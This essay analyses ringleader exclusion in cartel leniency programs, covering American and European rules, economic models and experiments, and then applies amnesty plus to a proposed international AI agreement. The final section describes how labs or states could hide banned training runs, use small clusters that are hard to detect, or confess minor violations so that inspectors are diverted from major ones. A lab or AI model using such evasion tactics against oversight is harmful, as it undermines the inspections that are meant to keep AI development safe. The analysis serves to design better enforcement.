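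That record should reassure a company worried about being called the leader after it has confessed. It is weaker evidence of how often the ringleader condition has kept companies out of the program. Prosecutions don't include applicants that withdrew or could not complete their applications, and marker counts omit companies whose lawyers advised them not to seek a marker. The Division has not published how many applicants it has refused on this ground.

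The definition may change. *US DOJ official eyes changes to antitrust leniency program* (Wilts, 2025) reported that Omeed Assefi, a senior official at the Division, expected "material changes" to the program before he left. But King & Spalding still relied on the existing FAQ in June 2026.

### How much pressure amounts to coercion

The Division has put much more effort into defining leadership than coercion. The 2017 FAQ has a question on what makes a company the leader or originator, but none on what makes it a coercer. The ordinary meaning of coercion covers threats, and probably serious economic pressure, against a company that does not want to take part.

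British guidance from 2013 is more specific, requiring clear, positive and successful steps to pressure an unwilling company into the cartel. Violence, credible threats of violence and blackmail would count. So would economic pressure strong enough to put the target at real risk of leaving the market, such as a large company organizing a boycott of a small one or cutting off an essential supply. Pressure that only reduced the target's profits would not count, nor would an agreed system for punishing members that cheat on the cartel.

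The last exception matters because most cartels need some threat of punishment. If every such threat counted as coercion, hardly any member of a stable cartel could get immunity. Under the British test, coercion means forcing a company to participate, not punishing it for breaking a promise it made freely.

The paving company example shows how the two American grounds differ. If the company offers its rivals small jobs in return for staying away from large ones, they may accept willingly, which would make it a leader but not a coercer. If it threatens to bid below cost until they go bankrupt, it is probably both. An American application could fail in either case, whereas in Europe only the threat would matter.

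### Europe's move from leaders to coercers

The European Commission's first leniency notice, from 1996, had a broader exclusion than the American one. A firm could not get full immunity if it had compelled another to take part, instigated the cartel or played a determining role in it. Several firms can each play a determining role, so Europe could exclude joint leaders that would have remained eligible in the United States. The same condition applied to reductions of 50% to 75%, so a ringleader could get at most half off its fine.

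In 2002 the Commission dropped instigators and leaders from the exclusion and kept only coercers. It said the change would give firms more certainty about how they would be treated. The 2006 notice, which replaced that version, excludes from immunity a firm that took steps to coerce others to join the cartel or remain in it, but the firm can still seek a reduced fine. A 2019 directive extended the coercer-only rule to EU member states' leniency programs.

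The table applies the three tests to the examples above. The entries are inferences from the wording, except where the Division itself gave the example.

| What the applicant did | United States now | EU, 1996 to 2002 | EU since 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared a decisive role with one other firm | Eligible | Probably ineligible | Eligible |
| Made the first invitation but had no special role afterwards | Eligible | Probably ineligible | Eligible |
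| Used its dominance to organize small, willing rivals | Ineligible | Ineligible | Eligible |
| Forced an unwilling rival to join | Ineligible | Ineligible | Ineligible for immunity, but may get a reduction |

American and European rules therefore differ less in practice than their wording suggests. They differ mainly in the case in the third row, a single dominant organizer that did not need to force anyone.

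The European Commission's fining guidelines still treat being a cartel's leader or instigator as an aggravating circumstance that can increase the fine. A leader that confesses first pays no fine, but otherwise it may pay more than an ordinary member. The American exclusion denies a sole leader immunity even if it confesses first.

Four other countries have moved in the same direction.

| Country | Earlier exclusion | Later rule |
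|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Firms that compelled others, instigated the cartel or played the leading role | Coercers only, since the mid-2000s |
| Canada | Instigators and leaders | Coercers, since 2007 |
| Australia | Coercers and the clear leader | Coercers only, since 2014 |
| Brazil | Leaders | No exclusion of leaders, under the 2011 competition law |

Narrowing the rule would make it easier for applicants to predict whether they are excluded. A company usually knows whether it threatened someone, but it may not know whether an authority will later decide that it led the cartel. That decision depends on what the other members did and on how they describe it once they have a reason to shift the blame. A company that has to decide within days whether to ask for a marker cannot settle that question first. The Division's narrow reading addresses the same problem but keeps the reference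 to leaders in the text, so an American applicant depends more on the prosecutors' interpretation than a European one does.

This broad agreement among authorities is not evidence that excluding leaders fails to deter cartels. Apart from the question of certainty for applicants, economists have studied how the exclusion affects firms deciding whether to form or lead a cartel.

### Individuals who led the cartel

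The Department of Justice has applied the same two-part condition to people since it issued its leniency policy for individuals in 1994. A person who fails this test is not assured of immunity, but the Division can still grant it case by case.

An executive may do better by confessing with the company than alone, because Type A protection for employees depends on the company's role in the cartel, not their own. Suppose a sales director at firm A and another at firm B ran a cartel. If A reports first, it qualifies for leniency because it was only one of two joint leaders, and its sales director is protected too, however central their role was.

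Price and Burnham explain that under Type B, prosecutors assess each employee individually, considering the importance of the case, the value and timing of the person's cooperation, the person's criminal history and share of the blame, and the interests of victims. A director who organized the cartel could therefore face charges even though the employer receives immunity. That risk gives the director a strong reason to push for a confession before the Division hears of the cartel from anyone else.

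The driving-force test also fits companies better than people. Economic power can distinguish a dominant manufacturer from its small rivals, but it is less useful for comparing sales managers who took part in the same cartel. Influence is presumably a better measure for them, judged by who called the meetings, who could overrule the others and whether the cartel would have continued without a given manager.

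### Ringleaders and whistleblower rewards

The Division extended the ringleader condition to the reward program it launched on July 8, 2025. A person who coerced others into the crime, or who was clearly its leader or originator, cannot collect a reward. Without that limit, someone could organize a cartel, report it and receive up to 30% of the fines that the other members' companies paid. The announcement, *Justice Department's Antitrust Division Announces Whistleblower Rewards Program*, presents the rewards as a source of leads from people with firsthand knowledge, a group that includes cartel participants.

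Ordinary participants can qualify for an antitrust reward, which makes this program more generous than the Criminal Division's pilot program for corporate whistleblowers. Under Department of Justice guidance for the pilot program, people involved in the crime can receive awards only if they had a minimal role and are "plainly among the least culpable". A sales manager who attended every cartel meeting but didn't organize the cartel would probably fail that test and could still receive an antitrust reward. King & Spalding add that such a person may also be able to get immunity through individual leniency.

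The first award, the $1 million payment in the used-vehicle case, indicates the size of awards but not how the Division applies the exclusion. According to the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division and U.S. Postal Service Make First-Ever Whistleblower Payment*, the auction platform EBLOCK agreed to a criminal fine of $3.28 million under a deferred prosecution agreement. The maximum reward, 30% of that fine, would be $984,000, so presumably the announced figure is rounded and the whistleblower received about the maximum.

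EBLOCK bought another platform, Company A, in November 2020 and did not act immediately to end the bid-rigging there. Until February 2022, people at Company A conspired with people at Company B to share confidential bidding information and agree on the most that either would bid for certain vehicles. Company A's staff gave Company B special access to Company A's site, and the conspirators pooled and split the profits. They also placed fake bids to raise the prices other buyers paid.

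On these facts, neither company appears to have been the single driving force. Company A controlled the platform, but Company B was its only named partner and shared in the proceeds, much like the two-firm cartel in the FAQ. The Division did not disclose who the whistleblower was or whether that person had taken part, so the award could have gone to a bystander, a minor participant or one of several organizers.

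## Whether excluding ringleaders weakens or strengthens cartels

Part of the case for excluding ringleaders is moral. Without the exclusion, a company could recruit others into a cartel, report them and escape punishment while they are punished. The exclusion may also prevent some cartels from forming. A company that cannot get immunity later has more to lose by starting a cartel, and no cartel forms if every company waits for another to take the lead.

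In the earlier example, firms A and B raced to confess, so each had an even chance of immunity and an expected loss of $50 million. If A cannot get immunity because it led the cartel, B can confess without a rival and pay nothing, while A pays the full $100 million. The exclusion doubles A's expected loss and removes B's, so it deters leaders more and followers less, while the two firms' combined loss stays at $100 million.

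The case against exclusion is that an excluded ringleader gains nothing by confessing, so the other cartel members can trust it not to go to the prosecutor first. *Cartel Ringleaders and the Corporate Leniency Program* (Bos and Wandschneider, 2011) sets out both sides and cites the legal scholar Christopher Leslie, who argued in 2006 that ringleaders should stay eligible for leniency because this keeps cartel members suspicious of one another.

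### A partner that cannot confess

Marx and colleagues' model of firms with several cartels also shows how much this suspicion matters. In the model, two firms are under investigation, and one firm's lawyers have found enough evidence to support a confession. As before, *p* is the chance that prosecutors win without a confession, *f* is the fine, and *ℓ* is what a successful confessor still pays, with *f* and *ℓ* both expressed as multiples of the cartel profit.

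If the partner is ineligible, the firm has to worry only about the prosecutors. Silence is worth 1 − *p*(1 + *f*) and confession is worth −*ℓ*, so the firm confesses if *p* exceeds

(1 + *ℓ*) / (1 + *f*).

If the partner is eligible too, silence is riskier. The partner has usable evidence with probability *ρ* and may decide to use it. The threshold then falls by

*ρ*(*f* − *ℓ*) / (2(2 − *ρ*)(1 + *f*)).

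Suppose the fine equals the cartel profit, a firm that confesses pays nothing, and each firm finds evidence half the time. A firm's threshold for confessing is then 0.50 if its partner is ineligible for leniency and about 0.42 if its partner is eligible. Between those values, a firm with an eligible partner confesses only because it fears that its partner will.

Excluding the ringleader hurts prosecutors more than this gap suggests, because they also lose any confession from the ringleader. If their chance of winning without a confession is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, they convict in 50% of investigations when neither firm can get leniency, 56% when only one can, and about 63% when both can. Excluding the ringleader therefore removes about half of the increase in convictions that leniency brings.

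The gap between the thresholds depends on how easily firms can find evidence. If each finds it only 20% of the time, an eligible partner lowers the threshold by less than 0.03, because the partner probably has no evidence to offer. The gap also depends on the firm knowing that its partner is ineligible. If the definition of a ringleader is vague, the firm will still have some suspicion that its partner could confess, although the vagueness may also discourage a company that would have qualified from applying.

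### When exclusion prevents a cartel and when it protects one

These figures describe a cartel that already exists. *Denying Leniency to Cartel Instigators* (Chen, Ghosh and Ross, 2015) also models the earlier step, in which one of two firms has to propose the cartel. In the model, investigators may later open a case, and each firm then decides whether to confess. A single confession guarantees a conviction, which ends the cartel permanently.

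The table applies their model to illustrative numbers. Each firm earns $10 million a year from the cartel, could double that once by undercutting its partner, and values next year's money at 80% of this year's. Investigators open a case in 10% of years and win 30% of their cases without a confession.

| Fine for each firm | Both firms eligible for immunity | Ringleader excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Below $29 million | Cartel forms; both stay silent if investigated | Same |
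| $29–67 million | Cartel forms; both confess if investigated | Cartel forms; both stay silent |
| $67–100 million | Cartel forms; both confess if investigated | Cartel forms; only the follower confesses |
| $100–200 million | Cartel forms; both confess if investigated | No cartel |
| Above $200 million | No cartel | No cartel |

With a fine of $50 million, exclusion does only harm. The cartel forms under either rule, but the follower stops confessing because it no longer fears that the leader will confess first. With a fine of $150 million, exclusion prevents the cartel. A leader with an even chance of immunity expects to pay $7.5 million a year, which is less than its profit. If it cannot get immunity, it expects to pay $15 million, which is more than its profit, so it never proposes the cartel.

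Excluding ringleaders can even create a cartel if prosecutors rarely win without a confession. Suppose investigators open a case in 30% of years but win only 10% of their cases unaided, and the fine is $100 million. If both firms are eligible for leniency, both will confess when investigated. Each then expects to pay $15 million a year in fines to earn $10 million, so they don't collude. If the leader is ineligible, both can stay silent, which lowers the expected fine to $3 million a year and makes the cartel worth forming.

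Chen and colleagues also consider cartels whose members differ from each other. If the leader is the "weakest link", the member most likely to break the agreement and confess, excluding it from leniency makes its promises more believable and strengthens the cartel. They advise caution about such exclusions, even where a country thinks instigators deserve more of the blame.

### Cheating and reporting at the same time

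Firms in that model can report only after an investigation has opened, and the fine is fixed. Charistos (2022), in *Ringleader Discrimination in Leniency Policies*, lets a firm undercut its partner and report the cartel at the same time, before any investigation, and allows the fine to depend on the firm's current profit. A firm that undercuts its partner earns double for a year, so a fine proportional to profit also doubles.

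In the next table, each firm earns 100 a year from the cartel, the fine for a loyal member is 500, and investigators open a case in 10% of years. They would win 80% of their cases without a confession, which is enough to make every eligible firm confess once a case opens. The last column shows how much firms must value next year's money, at least, as a share of this year's, for the cartel to survive. A higher figure means the cartel is harder to sustain.

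| Rule for the ringleader | Its expected profit from a year of loyalty | Its payoff from cheating | Patience the cartel needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible at any time | 75 | 200 | 69% |
| Never eligible, fixed fine | 50 | 150 | 74% |
| Never eligible, fine in proportion to profit | 50 | 100 | 56% |
| Eligible only before an investigation | 50 | 200 | 83% |

Full exclusion always makes loyalty less profitable for the ringleader, who pays the whole fine if investigators open a case. It also makes cheating less profitable, because the ringleader can no longer report the cartel to protect itself. In this example, with a fixed fine, exclusion reduces the value of loyalty by a third and the value of cheating by only a quarter, so the ringleader is more tempted to cheat. With a proportional fine, exclusion halves the value of cheating, and the ringleader becomes more loyal. In the same example,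 full exclusion helps the cartel once more than a third of the fine depends on current profit.

Charistos therefore proposes partial exclusion. A ringleader could get immunity by reporting a cartel before an investigation but not by confessing afterwards. Cheating would be as profitable for the ringleader as it is without exclusion, but staying loyal would still be less profitable. A cartel could respond by giving its ringleader a larger share of the market. In the example, a two-thirds share would balance the two firms' positions and reduce the patience they need from 83% to 74%, still more than the 69% needed without exclusion.

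The current American policy excludes ringleaders both before and after an investigation begins. The 1993 version was strictest with ringleaders under Type A, so it was closer to the opposite of Charistos's proposal.

### Fines, firm size and cartel prices

Bos and Wandschneider study how excluding the ringleader from immunity affects the price a cartel can charge. Their model has at least three firms of different sizes. The cartel can charge a price only if the member most tempted to defect would stay loyal at that price. Exclusion makes membership less attractive to the ringleader and more attractive to the others, who have one fewer rival for immunity. The price can therefore rise only if another member's temptation to defect was limiting it and the ringleader would stay loyal at a higher price despite being excluded.

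Excluding the ringleader from immunity raises the cartel's price only if the ringleader's fine is low for its size. If each of three members would otherwise have had a one-in-three chance of immunity, the ringleader's fine per unit of production capacity must be less than two-thirds of the most tempted member's fine per unit. For example, a ringleader with a capacity of 40 and a fine of 20 would meet this condition if the most tempted member had a capacity of 10 and a fine of 10. The cartel must also have been unable to sustain the monopoly price without the exclusion.

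If fines are proportional to size, the condition can never hold, and exclusion either lowers the price or leaves it unchanged. Fines under the American guidelines rise at least in proportion to a company's affected sales, so in this model, excluding a cartel's largest member should not raise prices in the United States.

That conclusion depends on an assumption that favors exclusion. A firm that cheats in this model faces no fine for its earlier collusion, so it doesn't need leniency. The model therefore leaves out the effect Charistos warns about, that a ringleader who cannot report has less reason to cheat. *Four Essays on Optimal Antitrust Enforcement* (Wandschneider, 2014) notes that in a later version of the model, where a cheating firm can use leniency, exclusion may make the ringleader either more or less loyal.

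A cartel might also pay one member to lead. If only one firm can escape its fine, the members together save most when that firm faces the largest fine. They would therefore do best to pay their smallest member to be the ringleader, which cannot receive leniency. Bos and Wandschneider consider this unlikely, because known ringleaders are usually large and cartels struggle to agree on how to share profits. They cite research by Levenstein and Suslow in which bargaining problems ended about a quarter of cartel episodes.

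### Who can prove the case

In all the models above, one confession is enough for a conviction, so the ringleader's silence matters less than it would if only the ringleader knew the whole story. Jesko Herre and Alexander Rasch examined this problem in 2009 and, according to Bos and Wandschneider, found that authorities should offer ringleaders leniency when the chance of conviction is low, because their extra evidence may decide the case. When the chance is high, authorities should exclude them, because unequal treatment makes the cartel harder to hold together.

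Herre and Rasch later revised this work with Mimra. In that version, no single firm has enough evidence to secure a conviction, and cartel members can pay one another. Chen and colleagues describe the result as showing that exclusion has little effect when the ringleader has a lot of evidence, particularly if investigations are unlikely.

Blatter and colleagues (2018) reached a more favorable result, also for cases where one report may not be enough. They found that exclusion can help if the members' evidence is similar in strength, according to an earlier version of *Ringleader Discrimination in Leniency Policies* (Charistos, 2019). The authority then loses less by excluding the ringleader, because a follower can supply much the same evidence.

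### Four laboratory tests

Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2009), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, tested ringleader exclusion on pairs of subjects who repeatedly set prices and could first agree to discuss them, at the risk of a fine. Excluding the ringleader did not change how well leniency deterred cartels, but it led to higher prices. Chen and colleagues say the version published in 2012 found that exclusion weakened deterrence, whereas Wandschneider calls that effect small and statistically insignificant. He adds that subjects undercut their partners less often when ringleaders were excluded, which fits the idea that exclusion builds trust.

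In that experiment, the ringleader was the subject who first pressed a button to start a discussion. The cartels also had only two members, so excluding one from leniency left the other with no competitor for it. A three-player experiment by Michael Hesch in 2012 avoided the second problem, though it assigned the ringleader role at random in each period. Wandschneider reports that exclusion stabilized cartels and raised prices when the chance of detection was low (15%), and did the opposite when it was high (75%). Herre and Rasch's theory predicts the same pattern.

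Wandschneider gave the ringleader a more realistic role in an experiment with 114 students at the University of East Anglia. The students competed in groups of three for 20 periods. Each period, a computerized buyer bought one unit from the cheapest seller, paying up to 100. If all three members agreed to talk, the computer picked one at a time to suggest a price until the other two accepted. The member who suggested the accepted price became the ringleader. The authority found 20% of unreported cartels, and the full fine was 10% of the price a firm had chosen.

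| | Ringleader eligible | Ringleader excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Firms willing to discuss prices | 63% | 65% |
| Periods in which a group formed a cartel | 27% | 36% |
| Cartels in which someone undercut the agreed price | 52% | 63% |
| Eligible firms that reported their cartel | 81% | 44% |
| Cartels that at least one member reported | 100% | 52% |
| Average market price under a cartel | 65 | 58 |

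Exclusion led to significantly more cartels because the three members agreed unanimously more often, although firms were not significantly more willing to collude. It also nearly halved reporting by the members who could still report. With both effects combined, groups had an unreported cartel in about 17% of periods with exclusion and in none without it.

When ringleaders were excluded from leniency, cartel members undercut each other somewhat more often, although this difference is significant only at the 10% level. Wandschneider suggests that members no longer feared the ringleader would report them in revenge. Prices did not differ by a statistically significant amount, so he did not reproduce the price increase that Bigoni and colleagues had found with two firms.

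Exclusion had little chance to deter anyone because the fines were small. Three firms that shared a sale at 100 earned about 33 each, and the full fine was 10. If everyone eligible reported, the ringleader paid 10 with exclusion and 6.7 without it. In that case, exclusion added at most 3.3 points to the fine of a student who led a cartel, whereas a real company that led one might give up its only chance to avoid a ruinous fine.

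In *Do discriminatory leniency policies fight hard‐core cartels?*, Clemens and Rau (2019) allowed several members of the same cartel to become ringleaders. More subjects took the role when it made them ineligible for leniency, although exclusion should have discouraged them. According to an earlier version, *Do Leniency Policies facilitate Collusion?*, subjects also rarely reported their cartels, although theory predicted that they always would. A firm that gives up its eligibility for leniency shows its partners that it is committed to the cartel, which may be why subjects were willing to become ringleaders. Charistos reads the result as evidence that exclusion builds trust, and notes that cartels were less common when ringleaders remained eligible.

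Of the four experiments, only Hesch's found that exclusion weakened cartels, and only when the chance of detection was high (75%). Real authorities probably detect a far smaller share of cartels, so the laboratory evidence leans against exclusion. It is less informative about companies that risk very large fines or executives who risk prison.

### How common ringleaders are

Bos and Wandschneider examined 75 cartel decisions that the European Commission took from 2000 to 2010. In 14 of them, or 19%, the Commission named at least one ringleader and increased its fine for that role. Bos and Wandschneider define "ringleader" broadly, to include both instigators and leaders.

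| | Cartels, out of 14 with a ringleader |
|---|---|
| More than one ringleader | 10 |
| Largest member was a ringleader | 11 |
| A ringleader announced prices or carried out the agreement first | 10 |
| A ringleader organized the meetings or other communication | 9 |
| A ringleader encouraged other companies to join | 6 |
| Evidence that a ringleader used its market power to discipline unwilling companies | 3 |

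The true share is probably higher than 19%. The Commission has to defend a fine increase in court, so it may name a ringleader only when it has strong evidence. The increases ranged from 30% to 85% and averaged about 42%.

Only four of the 75 cartels had a single ringleader. American practice leaves joint leaders eligible for leniency, so a similar exclusion might have applied only to those four. It might not have excluded Roche and BASF, for example, which took turns announcing price increases in the vitamin cartels.

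The older European exclusion did apply to such companies. In five of the 14 cases, the Commission refused a ringleader full immunity or a reduction of more than half because of its leading role. Ringleaders in ten cases still received reductions of 10% to 50%. An excluded company may therefore have good reason to cooperate once an investigation has started, contrary to the models in which it gains nothing by confessing. An American company that cannot get immunity can also earn a discount for cooperating. Its partners have less to fear from it than from a company that could get immunity, but they cannot be sure it will stay silent.

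### When exclusion is likely to help

The effect of excluding ringleaders depends heavily on the number of members. The table extends the example of firms A and B, with a 10% chance of detection, to larger cartels with the same profits and fines. It shows how likely each eligible partner must be to confess before A does better by confessing too, assuming that partners decide independently and an excluded ringleader stays silent.

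| Members | Everyone eligible | Ringleader excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | A never confesses |
| 3 | 9% | 17% |
| 4 | 6% | 9% |
| 5 | 5% | 6% |

Exclusion removes the race to confess in a cartel of two, but in a cartel of five the other four still have three rivals each, so A needs only slightly more suspicion than before to confess. Exclusion also costs the ringleader less in a large cartel, because it had a smaller chance of winning the race. If every member confesses, exclusion raises the ringleader's expected fine from $80 million to $100 million in a cartel of five, and from $50 million to $100 million in a cartel of two. The extra $20 million may still discourage a company from leading the larger cartel, while exclusion adds little to the trust among its members.

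Excluding ringleaders from leniency can weaken or strengthen a cartel, depending on how its members differ. Exclusion is more useful if the cartel needs one particular company to lead it and cannot easily compensate that company for the risk. If any member could lead, the others can choose whichever has the least to lose. Exclusion is harmful if the leader is the member most likely to break away, since its partners then gain the most from knowing that it cannot get leniency for reporting them.

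The followers must also be able to prove the case without the leader, and the European cases suggest that this is often difficult. In the amino acids cartel, producers of lysine, an animal feed additive, sent their monthly sales figures to Ajinomoto, which tracked them for the group. In the marine hose cartel, Bridgestone allocated contracts and told members how to bid. Small companies that deal separately with one dominant organizer may know even less about the rest of the cartel. The American exclusion targets this kind of organizer, so it may turn away the only company with a full account of the cartel. Charistos's partial exclusion would let that company report before an investigation, when the authority has the least evidence of its own.

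## Amnesty plus and penalty plus in an agreement on AI

No authority has yet offered amnesty plus to an AI developer or to a state that promised to limit AI. Any claim about how amnesty plus or penalty plus would work in an AI agreement is therefore an inference from price-fixing. That inference can draw on proposals researchers have written since 2024, which are specific about what the parties must disclose but much less specific about what happens to a party that confesses.

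### Disclosure and punishment in current proposals

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) is the fullest draft of an agreement on AI. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt the development of superintelligence. The draft bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ computing operations, about a third of what was used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and requires states to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would rule on violations.

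The draft sets strict disclosure rules. A state that discovers a banned training run must report it and halt it. A state has 120 days to register its clusters and must update the register at least every 90 days. It may not deliberately hide violations from other states' remote monitoring, including satellites. Whistleblowers get protection from retaliation and can claim asylum.

Each state must also impose penalties heavy enough to deter its own researchers and organizations. If a state itself breaks the treaty, the Council can order extra monitoring, take away AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes. The draft never reduces any of these for a violator that confesses, and it contains no amnesty plus, penalty plus or ordinary leniency. The closest it comes to a reward is in an appendix on locating chips, which suggests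 that governments buy the chips or subsidize electricity for owners who move them into monitored facilities. That might persuade someone to hand in an undeclared cluster, but the payment is not linked to any other violation.

One definition in the draft would discourage labs from confessing. It presumes that any unauthorized training above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a lab that reports exceeding them by a few percent admits to the most serious offense in the treaty. An exception for labs that report promptly would fix this.

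*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogs 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on research that makes AI more capable. The paper doesn't specify penalties, though it suggests they might include prison, and it proposes no leniency for a lab that confesses. It does recommend paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving them 10% to 30% of the sanctions it collects.

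In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also favor rewards for employees. If the evidence against a party is ambiguous, they would have inspectors ask for clarification, investigate harder, demand a temporary shutdown or apply a partial penalty. They do not include a discount for confessing among these options. Enforcement is outside the scope of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

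In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) propose immunity for the first AI agent to report a scheme among colluding agents. Their proposal is for software on a platform whose operator sets the agents' rewards, and nobody can set a laboratory's or a government's rewards so directly.

### What the two rules rely on

Amnesty plus and penalty plus depend on five features of price-fixing that an AI agreement may lack:

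- A firm can have a second cartel that investigators would not find just by looking into the first.
- Each cartel has several guilty members, and each can fear that another will confess first.
- The authority can reduce a fine without giving up anything else it needs.
- Firms have reason to trust the authority's promises.
- Investigators have a real chance of finding the second cartel without a confession.

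### Violations by labs

A secret training run needs chips, so an undeclared cluster and a banned run will often be part of the same project. If inspectors seize the cluster and its logs, the lab has nothing left to confess. Violations are more likely to be separate if they involve different sites or partners, such as a run on rented chips abroad or banned research by a small team elsewhere in the company. The Antitrust Division gives some weight to whether it would have found the second cartel anyway, and an AI authority could do the same.

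A lab may have several accomplices. Baker and colleagues list the people likely to know about large-scale hidden computing, including data-center builders, maintenance crews, chip suppliers, and finance and legal staff. But suppliers will race to confess only if they are liable themselves and eligible for immunity. If the second violation involves only one lab, that lab has no rival for the discount, and amnesty plus may make the violation more attractive, as it does when only one firm belongs to both cartels.

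An authority can cut a lab's fine or shorten its ban on buying chips. But it has to make this leniency conditional on the lab stopping the run, giving up the model and accepting inspection, because these measures protect everyone else. A firm with immunity must likewise leave its cartel. The draft treaty also leaves penalties for labs to each state, so a lab with chips in three countries might get a reduced penalty in one and the full penalty in the other two.

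Labs will take time to trust a new AI authority. The Division has had since 1993 to show that it keeps its promises, but the first lab to consider confessing to the new authority would have only the rules to rely on.

The chance of detection depends mostly on how many chips a project uses. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors could find data centers with 10,000 or more chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Scher also cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100 chips, which he considers effectively undetectable. A lab with a huge cluster therefore has some reason to confess before inspectors arrive, but a team with eight chips has almost none unless a member might report it.

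### Violations by states

The rules fit states less well. If inspectors found a secret government cluster, other states would probably treat any training run on it, and any other hidden site, as part of the same betrayal. States would struggle to agree on what counted as a second violation, let alone on a discount for confessing it.

A state running its own secret project also has no guilty partner that might confess first, unless it pools chips with another state or builds on another state's territory. Without such a partner, only the state's own people could reveal the project before it does. Google listed 1,254 contributors to its Gemini models, which gives some idea of how many people might know about a large project. But Baker and colleagues warn that a state could use a small, loyal and closely watched group, and that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs.

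People involved in wrongdoing sometimes report it. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers in their sample were insiders and that 20% to 33% were complicit. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers faced retaliation, and four received death threats. The sample consists of well-known, successful cases, so it cannot show how many people knew about similar wrongdoing and said nothing. A state that controls the police and the borders can retaliate more severely than most employers.

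The draft treaty's Council acts by consensus, so its two most powerful members, the United States and China, could each block a finding against itself. Neither would then face a Council penalty that leniency could reduce. The Council could offer other states lighter sanctions, but it could not promise them safety from attack, because the draft lets each member take Protective Actions on its own and has the Council review them.

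Challenge inspections, which inspectors carry out at suspected sites at short notice, also need the Council's consensus, so the Council cannot be relied on to expose its own members. The draft partly makes up for this by having American and Chinese intelligence agencies check each other independently. Even so, Scher considers the hardest problem to be data centers that the inspectors don't know about.

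Amnesty plus would thus be more useful inside each state than between states. A government that offered it to labs would probably discover more banned runs, and the draft already requires governments to report any they discover. For this to work, other states would have to agree not to punish a government for violations that it uncovered and stopped. Amnesty plus is harder to apply to a lab acting on its government's orders, because the government offering the discount would also be an accomplice.

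### Two labs and a secret training run

Suppose inspectors have found an undeclared cluster that labs A and B shared, and each lab owes a penalty of 60. The labs are also partway through a banned training run on rented chips, which inspectors don't know about. The finished model would be worth 1,000 to each lab, and the penalty for the run is 100. Amnesty plus cancels the whole 60 for a lab that confesses to the run.

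The formula for two cartels gives the chance of detection above which the labs confess even if they trust each other. The last column shows, for a 30% chance of detection, how likely A must think B is to confess before A does better by confessing too.

| Rule | Labs confess if the chance of detection exceeds | Suspicion needed at a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency alone | 1,000/1,100 = 0.91 | 93% |
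| Amnesty plus | 940/1,100 = 0.85 | 88% |
| Amnesty plus, and six times the penalty for the run | 940/1,600 = 0.59 | 58% |

In the earlier price-fixing example, the same refund of 60 lowered the threshold from 0.50 to 0.20, because the second cartel was worth only 100. Here the refund is 6% of what the labs stand to gain. A more realistic discount of a quarter of the first penalty would lower the threshold by little more than one percentage point. The authority would have to give a confessing lab 450 to bring the threshold down to 0.50 through rewards alone. That is seven and a half times what the lab owes for the cluster, so most of it would be a payment for having broken the agreement.

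The heavier penalty accounts for nearly all of the drop in the threshold. Multiplying the penalty by six would lower the threshold to 0.63 even without amnesty plus. It would also make the labs more afraid of each other, since the loser of a race to confess would owe 600. But a penalty of that size may exceed what a lab can pay, and a lab that expects its new model to put the lab beyond anyone's control won't expect to pay at all.

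Making the secret model less valuable may be more practical. If it were worth 100 instead of 1,000, amnesty plus would lower the threshold to 0.20 with no increase in the penalty. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor what declared chips do, which would make an unapproved model hard to run on a large scale and so worth much less to its owner. Scher adds that inspectors could check training code on monitored clusters for methods developed in secret research. These checks wouldn't help if the lab wanted the model for something that needs few chips, such as designing a cyberattack.

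The arithmetic also favors confession more for individuals. An engineer might gain only 5 from the run and regard prison as a loss of 100. With immunity for the first to confess, the engineer does better by confessing once the chance of detection passes 5%, even if every colleague stays silent. But if retaliation would cost the engineer 50, the threshold rises to 52%. Protecting people who confess may therefore matter more than adjusting the discount for their employer.

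### Small confessions that shield a large project

A lab could confess a minor violation to protect a major one, much as a firm might give up a sacrificial cartel. Suppose inspectors have found neither the cluster nor the run, and lab A reports the cluster. The inspectors may conclude that A is honest and spend their time elsewhere. With a prize of 1,000 and a penalty of 100, each percentage-point drop in the chance that they find the run is worth 11 to the lab. Even if A had to pay the full 60 for the cluster, confessing would be worthwhile if it lowered that chance by about 5.5 points. With immunity for the cluster, A would lose only the use of the chips.

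When a lab confesses to a minor violation, the authority should therefore investigate the lab more closely. If the extra scrutiny raised the chance of finding a secret run by five points, the expected loss for a lab with such a run would rise by 55, while an innocent lab would only be inconvenienced. As with cartel profiling, this would discourage some confessions. That seems acceptable for minor violations, but the authority should be more careful about deterring labs with serious violations to report.

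States could exploit small confessions too. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one state, and a government with something to hide might confess to minor violations so that inspectors use up the limit on trivial sites. Inspections that follow a confession should not count toward the limit.

Roux's cap on the discount is also useful here. If the discount on the major penalty never exceeds the penalty for the violation that the lab confesses, the lab can't get a large reduction for a banned training run by confessing to a trivial cluster.

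### Confessions that come too late

A cartel member's confession can be useful even if it comes years late, because courts can still fine the other members and customers can still claim damages. In Beri and Baker's sample, ongoing wrongdoing with a known end date lasted a median of three years. A banned training run can finish much sooner. By Scher and colleagues' figures, 1,000 H100s would reach the treaty's limit in 12 days, and 10,000 would reach it in just over a day. The draft gives an accused state up to 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself.

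Some existing models took more computing than the draft allows, so crossing the limit would not in itself be a disaster. A run a thousand times the limit would occupy 100,000 chips for nearly four months. That leaves time for someone to confess, if the offer of leniency is already in place and people know about it.

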